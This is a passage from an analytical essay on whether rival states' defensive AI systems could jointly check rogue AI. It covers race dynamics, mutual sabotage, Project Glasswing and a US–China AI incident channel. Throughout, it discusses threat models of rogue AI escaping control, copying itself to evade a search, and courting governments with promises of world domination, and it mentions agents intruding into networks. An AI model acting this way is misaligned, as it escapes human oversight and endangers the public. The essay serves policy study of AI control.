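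When states' positions in the race become public, those that learn they are far apart compete less, and those that learn they are close cut corners. In a very decisive race, the second effect is larger because even a tiny lead wins. When luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting corners against a close rival, so the first effect is larger. In the paper's plotted example, the two effects balance when a state could raise its chance of beating an equal from 50 to 95 per cent by giving up half its precautions. A race for a system that could defeat every rival might well be that decisive, but a race to build somewhat better network defences probably would not be.

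Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate the calming effect with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and his co-authors think that accurate public knowledge might have prevented the build-up. This is doubtful, because the United States still expanded its force to more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after learning that it was ahead.

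Their result matters for inspections because B may hurry to overtake A's defender if inspectors report that it is only slightly ahead. If inspectors confirm only that the defender has no stolen passwords or unreported software flaws, B learns what it needs for its safety and much less about the race. Real owners will usually know something between these two, and they will learn it late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models such a delay, with rivals able to see a company's internal capabilities only when it deploys them.

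Emery-Xu and his co-authors also tried a version of their model in which the loser of the race affects safety. The race was more dangerous in this version, because each state bears less of the responsibility for the outcome. A rogue system can escape from the second-best laboratory as well as from the best, so this version fits the argument here better than the original.

### Estimates of how much haste costs

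Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a race among three AI companies. The race runs from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Racing companies take 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the computing power each could use to make AI more capable, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4 per cent. The companies race because each wants the commercial prize for finishing first and bears only part of the danger its speed creates.

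The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so the model can't be used to estimate how dangerous the real race is. It is more useful for comparing remedies. If every company raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent but kept racing, the model's chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 per cent. A company that slowed down alone would achieve much less than a common rule, because its rivals would slow only part of the way. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so it would not slow the race, but its audits could still lower the risk by improving safety work.

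Gan also gives LeCun some unexpected support, arguing that if every company published its findings on capabilities immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Gan concedes that real releases come late, leave things out and reach foreign rivals. They would also reach anyone who wanted to build a rogue system.

There is some experimental evidence that people behave as these models suggest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants raced in pairs. In each round a player could take either one safe step or an unsafe step and a half, which paid more but raised the risk of a setback if the player won or tied. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and falling behind also made it more likely.

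This is weak evidence. The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players took about as many risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 90 per cent as when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The findings about rivals came from a later search through the data. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas a rogue system would endanger everyone.

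Optimists can answer that owners have selfish reasons to be careful, since a system that escapes control may damage its owner's networks first. Owners can also make deals, such as the pact described in *The IAEA Solution*, in which the trailing country gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no court to enforce it because both countries do better by keeping it. When the prize for winning is high, however, it works only for some sizes of the gap between them. *Safety Not Guaranteed* likewise finds that a trailing country will wait before using a risky technology if it has little capability or is only moderately hostile to the leader.

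This reply succeeds only if owners gain little from speed or bear most of the harm from their own accidents. A government can create either condition among its own companies by limiting their pace or making them pay for the damage. Governments would need an agreement with one another that each could verify. Rendall and his co-authors warn that a race also encourages secrecy and makes joint safety research harder, so owners may become unable to reach such an agreement just when they need it.

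Haste and mistrust are most dangerous together. Suppose haste raises the rogue share from 2 to 10 per cent, with m still at 3. If every defender takes part, the limit is 25 per cent and the defenders win easily. If mistrust cuts participation to 30 per cent but the rogue share stays at 2 per cent, the limit falls to 9 per cent and the defenders still win. If both happen, the rogue share of 10 per cent exceeds the 9 per cent limit, and the defenders lose.

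### When a hunt looks like an attack

Suppose A's defender enters a hospital network in B to delete copies of a rogue system. B's security staff see a foreign intruder disabling programs. They lock it out, and B's defender attacks the data centre that A's defender runs on. Even if nobody is hurt, the rogue copies survive.

A small chance of such a mistake adds up over a large hunt. If the rogue system has copies in twelve countries, and the operation in each has a 5 per cent chance of starting a clash, the chance of at least one clash is 46 per cent. A clash could severely weaken the check. Suppose A and B each hold 47.5 per cent of all capability, and the rogue side holds 5 per cent but takes 15 per cent to match. Together, A and B have more than six times what they need. If a clash ties up or destroys 90 per cent of their defenders, they are left with 9.5 per cent and lose to the rogue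 side.

B may also be unable to find out who is responsible. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, by Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), lists the loss of confident attribution among the ways AI could make deterrence fail. A rogue system could exploit this by attacking A from machines in B. Rendall and his co-authors add that one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already compromised its forces, so both sides could expect to do well.

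A conflict that starts in software could lead to physical attacks. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a government afraid of a rival's superintelligence project might target its data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, believing that the war would stay limited. The same data centres might run the AI systems that both countries need to defend against a rogue one.

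The evidence for this danger is mostly argument and analogy. Governments have broken into one another's networks for decades, and the victims have rarely responded with force. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. These are good reasons to doubt that a hunt would start a war, but the check can fail without one if B locks A's defender out just long enough for the rogue system to escape.

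### Whether a common enemy would unite the owners

The optimist can reply with an argument from the political scientist Stephen Walt. In the 1980s he revised balance-of-power theory by arguing that states ally against whichever state threatens them most, even if another state is stronger. He held that a state's threat depends on its total power, how near it is, how well it can attack and how aggressive it seems. Britain and the United States fought beside the Soviet Union against Hitler, although they distrusted Stalin, because Hitler was the more urgent danger.

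A rogue system would be very threatening by Walt's measures, because it is already on its victims' computers, can attack, and has shown harmful aims. A's defender may be more powerful, but A's intentions are only uncertain. So B might tolerate A's defender while the rogue system was loose. Generous and his co-authors point out that rival powers have cooperated in this way before, to keep nuclear weapons from spreading.

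The difficulty is timing. A rogue system seems least threatening at the start, when it has little power and defenders could beat it most easily. Rearranging the balance condition gives the fraction of aligned capability needed to beat a rogue share s:

f > m × s/(1 − s).

Suppose m is 3 and the rogue share starts at 1 per cent and doubles every week.

| Weeks since the escape | Rogue share | Fraction that owners must commit |
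|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3% |
| 2 | 4% | 13% |
| 4 | 16% | 57% |
| 5 | 32% | More than 100% |

In the first week, a single large owner could defeat the rogue system in the table without help. After a month, more than half of all aligned capability would have to join in, and a week later even a complete alliance would lose. The alliance against Hitler came together only after he had conquered much of Europe, and it could still win because he could not double his strength every week. Cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons was even slower and took years of negotiation. Real rogue systems may grow far more slowly than the one in the table, especially if they have to steal every machine they use, which would give owners much more time to unite.

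A rogue system might also try to keep its enemies apart. Rendall and his co-authors cite a scenario in which such a system sends its code and instructions to governments with little to lose, and promises to help them dominate the world. Walt thought that states do sometimes join the threatening side, especially if they are weak and have no allies available. A government that accepted such an offer would shelter the system's copies on its territory and would probably treat any defender that came for them as an invader.

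The reply therefore succeeds if owners recognise the rogue system as a common enemy while it is still small, and if each expects the others to use their defenders only against it. The volunteer's dilemma makes this harder, since every owner would rather someone else acted first. Owners could make this more likely by agreeing in advance what evidence would identify a rogue system and who would act on it. An early accident that frightened everyone but did little harm might also help.

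### Mutual sabotage

Another reply accepts that the owners will remain rivals and relies on their ability to hurt one another. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, no state tries to dominate the others through AI, because each knows that its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals might secretly spoil the training of a model, attack the data centre through its networks or, as a last resort, bomb it.

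A state's rivals have two reasons to intervene. If the state loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy. In a passage that Rendall and his co-authors quote, proponents of mutual sabotage recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI rather than fall behind. Sabotage is supposed to make that gamble pointless. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that sabotage would slow both sides, which would make haste less of a problem.

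But mutual sabotage is very different from having defenders police rogue systems together. It targets a rival government's project, usually while the AI is still in training, and works through fear of what the rival will do. Joint policing deals with a system that has already escaped, and it needs rivals to let one another's defenders work. Like other threats, sabotage would deter governments better than it would deter rogue systems, which Generous and his co-authors think might be impossible to deter.

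*Superintelligence Strategy* deals separately with "rogue actors", by which it means terrorists and small hostile states. It proposes to keep AI from them through nonproliferation, which involves tracking advanced chips, guarding the weights of powerful models and building safeguards into AI systems. These measures would reduce the number of rogue systems, but somebody would still have to stop the ones that appeared.

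Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work even between states. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled a 2025 essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Rendall and his co-authors say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a project, and *Against racing to AGI* suggests that better surveillance and security might make sabotage infeasible. States could then threaten only missile strikes, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable. A threat to bomb a nuclear-armed state's data centres is hard to believe, and carrying it out could start a nuclear war.

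The reliability of sabotage matters because a state would lose much less from a failed project than from a nuclear war. If the state would gain four times as much from dominance as it would lose from a failed project, then under the earlier rule for deterrence, G/(G + L), rivals would need more than an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project. They would have to find it in time as well as damage it.

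Hendrycks and his co-authors consider AI projects relatively easy to sabotage. They admit that the balance needs care, and their remedies address some of the critics' worries. They propose that states tell one another beforehand how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people, and let rivals see some of what happens inside. They consider preparing cyberattacks on data centres a well-defined technical task, but see agreeing on thresholds and watching rival projects as much messier problems.

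These measures would make misunderstandings less likely, but they don't make sabotage reliable against a well-protected project. Openness is also subject to the transparency–security trade-off. MAIM depends on some exposure, since each side has to remain vulnerable. This fits poorly with defence against rogue systems, which requires owners to fix the same weaknesses that a saboteur would use.

Mutual sabotage could support the hope that many AI systems will check rogue ones if states can detect a bid for dominance early, stop it without starting a war, and keep their defensive AI systems safe while their largest training projects remain exposed. States might be able to separate the two by running them in different buildings on different networks. But each state would still need to keep ways into its rival's data centres ready, and the rival could not be sure that the state would use them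 only against a bid for dominance.

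## What happened when defenders were given powerful cyber models in 2026

No government is known to have sent an AI system into a rival's networks to hunt a rogue one. The nearest case began on 7 April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic gave selected organisations a model that is exceptionally good at breaking into software, so that they could fix their own software. If the security dilemma applied, we would expect outsiders to doubt that the purpose was defensive and to try to get a similar model. Some did, though fear of the defenders is only one possible reason.

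### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model Claude Mythos Preview as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks, with almost no human guidance, the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video-processing program FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

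Anthropic decided not to release the model publicly. A draft announcement had already leaked through a badly configured publishing system, warning of coming models that could exploit flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders", according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. Its eleven outside launch partners, all based in the United States, were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source software.

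The partners were to search their own systems and open-source code for flaws, fix them and share what they learned. But the announcement gave outsiders reasons to doubt that the purpose was purely defensive. It named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored attacks and argued that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. It also said that Anthropic was discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with American officials.

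By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. It expected many other AI companies to have equally capable models within six to twelve months, and feared that some would release them without safeguards.

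The project also helped people outside it. Once Linux or a web browser is patched, users in China can install the patch too. But Anthropic found that checking, reporting and patching flaws had become slower than finding them. If the partners kept finding 5,000 serious flaws a month and each took three months to patch, about 15,000 would be unpatched at any time, each known to some insiders but not to most other people running the same software.

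To make its handling of the flaws checkable, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash for many of those it had not yet disclosed. This is the same kind of code that would let B recognise A's model without seeing it. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can confirm that it already knew them in April. But a hash does not show whom else Anthropic told in the meantime, and a rival government would most like to know whether that included American intelligence agencies.

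### The view from Beijing

On 24 June Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, told a conference in Beijing that China needed its own version of Mythos. Shen (2026), in *Mutually assured disruption?*, reports that he called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said it had made finding flaws a hundred times faster. He thought the Americans had been "astute" to create Glasswing, but complained that American organisations could use Mythos to look for flaws in Chinese systems while the Chinese could not even get a glimpse of it.

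Zhou was worried by what the model could do, whatever its owner said it was for, and he did not need evidence that any partner had scanned a Chinese network. Jervis would expect an outsider to reason this way. Zhou also had a point that did not depend on American intentions. If criminals were soon going to have similar tools, China was losing time it could have used to find and fix its own flaws.

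He also said that a Chinese model would provide a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability", similar to the way nuclear-armed states deter one another. A model that only found flaws in Chinese software would protect China, but to deter the United States, China would have to convince it that the model could seriously damage American networks. An American official who learned of such a project would have good reason to see the model as a weapon.

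Zhou's company might well profit if China built what he asked for. The Chinese government was milder in public. A month earlier, after President Trump met President Xi in Beijing, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun had said that the two countries would begin a dialogue on AI and should work together on its development and governance. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* mentions Mythos as one reason cybersecurity had become pressing. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides particularly wanted to keep such models away from "non-state actors", and both governments could agree on that without trusting each other.

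China's official complaints have been more about chips than about Mythos. On 16 November the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the restrictions, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). On 1 December the commerce ministry said American rules on chips and foreign computing power were an attempt to suppress Chinese AI. It also objected to American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups for allegedly stealing trade secrets.

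The same statement, reported in UDN's *美政府示警大陸投資風險 陸商務部批：惡意干涉中國內政*, defended new Chinese laws that Washington had warned investors about. The ministry said the laws were defensive and aimed at no particular country, that law-abiding companies had nothing to worry about, and that only those who impose sanctions freely get nervous when others protect their rights. Senator Connally made much the same argument for the NATO treaty in 1949. These laws concern business rather than hacking, but the exchange shows that each government expects the other to accept assurances it would not accept itself.

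### The same model at the NSA

The National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications and protects American government networks. According to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, The New York Times reported that the agency was testing Mythos for both. Officials said it was using the model to examine American military networks and to look for weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. It was testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks.

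If the report is accurate, Zhou was right about what Americans might do with the model, although he had been talking about Glasswing's partners, not the NSA. The tests do not show that the United States planned an attack, since an agency can learn how to protect its own networks by studying how a model attacks well-defended ones. But it could do that on American networks or on copies, without looking for real weaknesses in Chinese ones.

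The NSA was doing this while the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic. In mid-July the Air Force told contractors to remove the company's products from software used in weapons and control systems by 1 September, but about a month later it told them that they did not have to do so immediately. Anthropic had wanted 25 pages of restrictions on military use, which were negotiated down to two conditions: the military must not use its products for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic was willing to risk military business over these conditions, but neither would stop an American official from using Mythos to break into a Chinese ministry.

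A senior official who had recently left office compared giving up Mythos entirely to "unilateral disarmament". An owner in the assurance game reasons this way when it expects its rival to arm and fears being caught unarmed. The comparison also treats Mythos as a weapon, though Anthropic had presented it as a tool for repairing software. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said that comparing AI with "digital nuclear weapons" was not misplaced. Zhou had used almost the same words in Beijing.

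### Allies and competitors

Friendly countries had little reason to fear that the United States would attack them with Mythos, but they could not be sure of getting or keeping it. The June expansion brought in organisations from abroad, but AISI was the only foreign government body to receive Mythos for safety testing, and even AISI had to wait for later models in September. Anthropic also announced that the American government had issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

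The programme continued after the suspension. On 6 October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security teams that pass its checks, all with weaker filters than the public gets and all including the newer Mythos 5.1. But a government that relied on an American model to protect its power grid could reasonably conclude that Washington might withdraw it in a crisis. That is a good reason for the government to want its own model, and it has little to do with the security dilemma, because the government fears losing access to the American model rather than being attacked with it. The effect on other countries could still be the same, since if ten middle powers built models for this reason, their neighbours would have ten more owners to worry about.

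Anthropic's American competitor OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, five months after Glasswing launched. OpenAI's description of the model's hacking skills closely resembles Anthropic's description of Mythos, and OpenAI also kept the most dangerous functions from the general public. Ordinary competition for customers was enough to produce a rival model that quickly, and OpenAI was not acting out of fear that Anthropic would hack it.

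### The incident channel

The US–China talks became more concrete on 20 September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase, one of Glasswing's partners. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry called the talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI, and *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026) notes that they were part of trade negotiations.

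Xi visited Washington later that week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold the next round of their dialogue in November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House preferred the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

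Bessent suggested that the US and China could discuss what to do about AI agents that nobody can control, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 wanted the two governments to use the November talks to agree on which kinds of behaviour count as a serious loss of control. They would then have to settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a government that fails to report one.

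The channel's usefulness will depend on these details. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who will answer on each side. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raises a harder problem. If AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he writes, it is unclear how one government could assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

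A warning sent before the other side notices an intrusion is much more convincing than a denial after it is discovered, because an attacker would also deny responsibility but would lose surprise by sending a warning. Suppose B initially thinks an intrusion from A is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. A would warn B first in 80 per cent of accidents but only 5 per cent of attacks, and would deny responsibility after all accidents and 95 per cent of attacks. A warning would then raise B's estimate of the chance of an accident from 50 to about 94 per cent, while a denial, considered alone, would raise it only to about 51 per cent.

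| What A does | B's estimate that the intrusion is an attack |
|---|---|
| Warns B first | 6% |
| Denies it afterwards | 49% |
| Gives no warning | 83% |

The last row is a danger as well as a benefit, because an innocent owner that gives no warning looks guilty, and owners cannot warn anyone about an escape they have not noticed. OpenAI's alarm about the agents that attacked Hugging Face came six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. Australia did not learn until September that an OpenAI agent had entered its Medicare portal in June. If American companies are often this slow, the channel will carry few early warnings, and Chinese officials would be wrong to treat silence as a sign of an attack. They would need to know how well the companies monitor their agents before they could interpret the silence.

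Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the channel was being set up. He also expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. Bessent later said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

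The dialogue was due on 27 November, a date both sides had confirmed, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Three days before, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned for that month. It is unclear whether it took place. Even if it did, one meeting was unlikely to achieve much. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times.

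### Fear, profit or an older race

The security dilemma predicts that outsiders in a case like this will disbelieve the defensive assurances and respond in kind. But other explanations predict some of the same reactions.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of the defenders | Zhou's demand for a deterrent, and the former official's fear of disarming alone | The governments' decision to open talks instead of only arming |
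| Commercial competition | OpenAI's rapid release of Astra, and Zhou's business interests | The NSA's tests on foreign networks |
| A race that began before Mythos | Earlier Chinese intrusions and American limits on chip sales | Zhou's focus on China's exclusion from Glasswing |
| Offensive intent | The NSA's search for weaknesses in rivals' networks | Anthropic's reporting of flaws that an attacker could have kept |

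Zhou's speech is weaker evidence about China's motives than its language suggests. He may have been frightened, promoting his industry, or both. Suppose only the first two were possible and each was equally likely before the speech. If a frightened expert would make such a speech 90 per cent of the time and a salesman 80 per cent, the speech would raise the chance that he was frightened only from 50 to 53 per cent.

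The older race probably explains most of the building on the Chinese side. Chinese hackers had already got into American communications and infrastructure networks in the Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon campaigns. American experts quoted by Hindustan Times think China may be six months or less behind the United States in developing the most advanced models. Anthropic attributes Mythos's hacking skills to its general ability to write code and reason, which every leading developer is trying to improve for commercial reasons. So if China was six months behind in April, one would expect a Chinese model of similar ability around October, even if nobody in China had heard of Glasswing.

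A Chinese model like Mythos would therefore be poor evidence of a security dilemma. The evidence would be stronger if China built one much sooner than its general progress implied, trained it specifically to break into American networks, or gave it first to the armed forces and cited Glasswing as the reason. Zhou, the founder of a security company, asked for something close to this in a speech, but that does not show that the government agreed.

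Offensive intent is harder to distinguish from fear of attack. The NSA's tests and the Chinese intrusions could be preparations for aggression, or each government could want to be able to retaliate if the other struck first. Anthropic's conduct looks defensive, since it reported the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws to the software's maintainers, and an owner that wanted to use the flaws would have kept them secret. But Anthropic's restraint is little evidence of how an intelligence agency with access to the same model would use it.

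The evidence therefore supports the prediction about disbelief better than the prediction about matching. Zhou publicly denied that a model in American hands was purely defensive, and the NSA's reported tests gave others a good reason to agree with him. There is much less evidence that Glasswing led anyone to build a model they would not have built anyway. The two governments also agreed to talks in May, within weeks of the launch, which is some evidence against a simple spiral. The talks are weak evidence of restraint, though, because governments that intend to keep arming also have reasons to talk. TechRadar reported that Bessent was still arguing in November that American laboratories must keep their lead.

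### Guarding software and hunting rogue systems

Glasswing's partners were protecting their own software and code they shared with everyone else, not entering foreign networks to delete a rogue AI system. Patching one's own software is one of the least threatening things a defender can do, yet some outsiders compared the model to a nuclear weapon. A defensive AI built to enter other countries' networks might well alarm them more.

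That does not follow automatically, because a rogue system would also threaten the people who feared the defender. China could see little benefit from Glasswing beyond patches that arrived some time after the Americans had learned of the flaws. If an escaped AI were shutting down Chinese hospitals, officials in Beijing might accept help they would otherwise refuse. We can't tell from Glasswing whether their fear of the rogue system would outweigh their fear of the defender.

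The project also did not test whether rivals would commit their defenders to a joint effort, or whether one would mistake another's search for an attack. Nor did it test whether many defenders could find a system that was hiding from them. Such a system could copy itself to another machine during the search, which a flaw in FFmpeg cannot do, however difficult it is to find.

Zhou's complaint suggests a practical way to make defenders less alarming. He objected to China's exclusion as well as to the model's power, and an owner can do something about exclusion without giving its rival the model. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body of private and public organisations might eventually take over large projects like Glasswing. If such a body reported flaws to Chinese and American software maintainers at the same time, China would also benefit from the search. American agencies would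 then have less time to use a flaw before China could repair it, so some of their officials would probably oppose the idea.

Sharing reports of rogue systems would be harder, because somebody has to act on them. If American officials found copies of an escaped agent on servers in China, they could use the incident channel to tell Beijing where the copies were. The two governments have not announced any rule about who may delete such copies, or how long the United States should wait if China does nothing.
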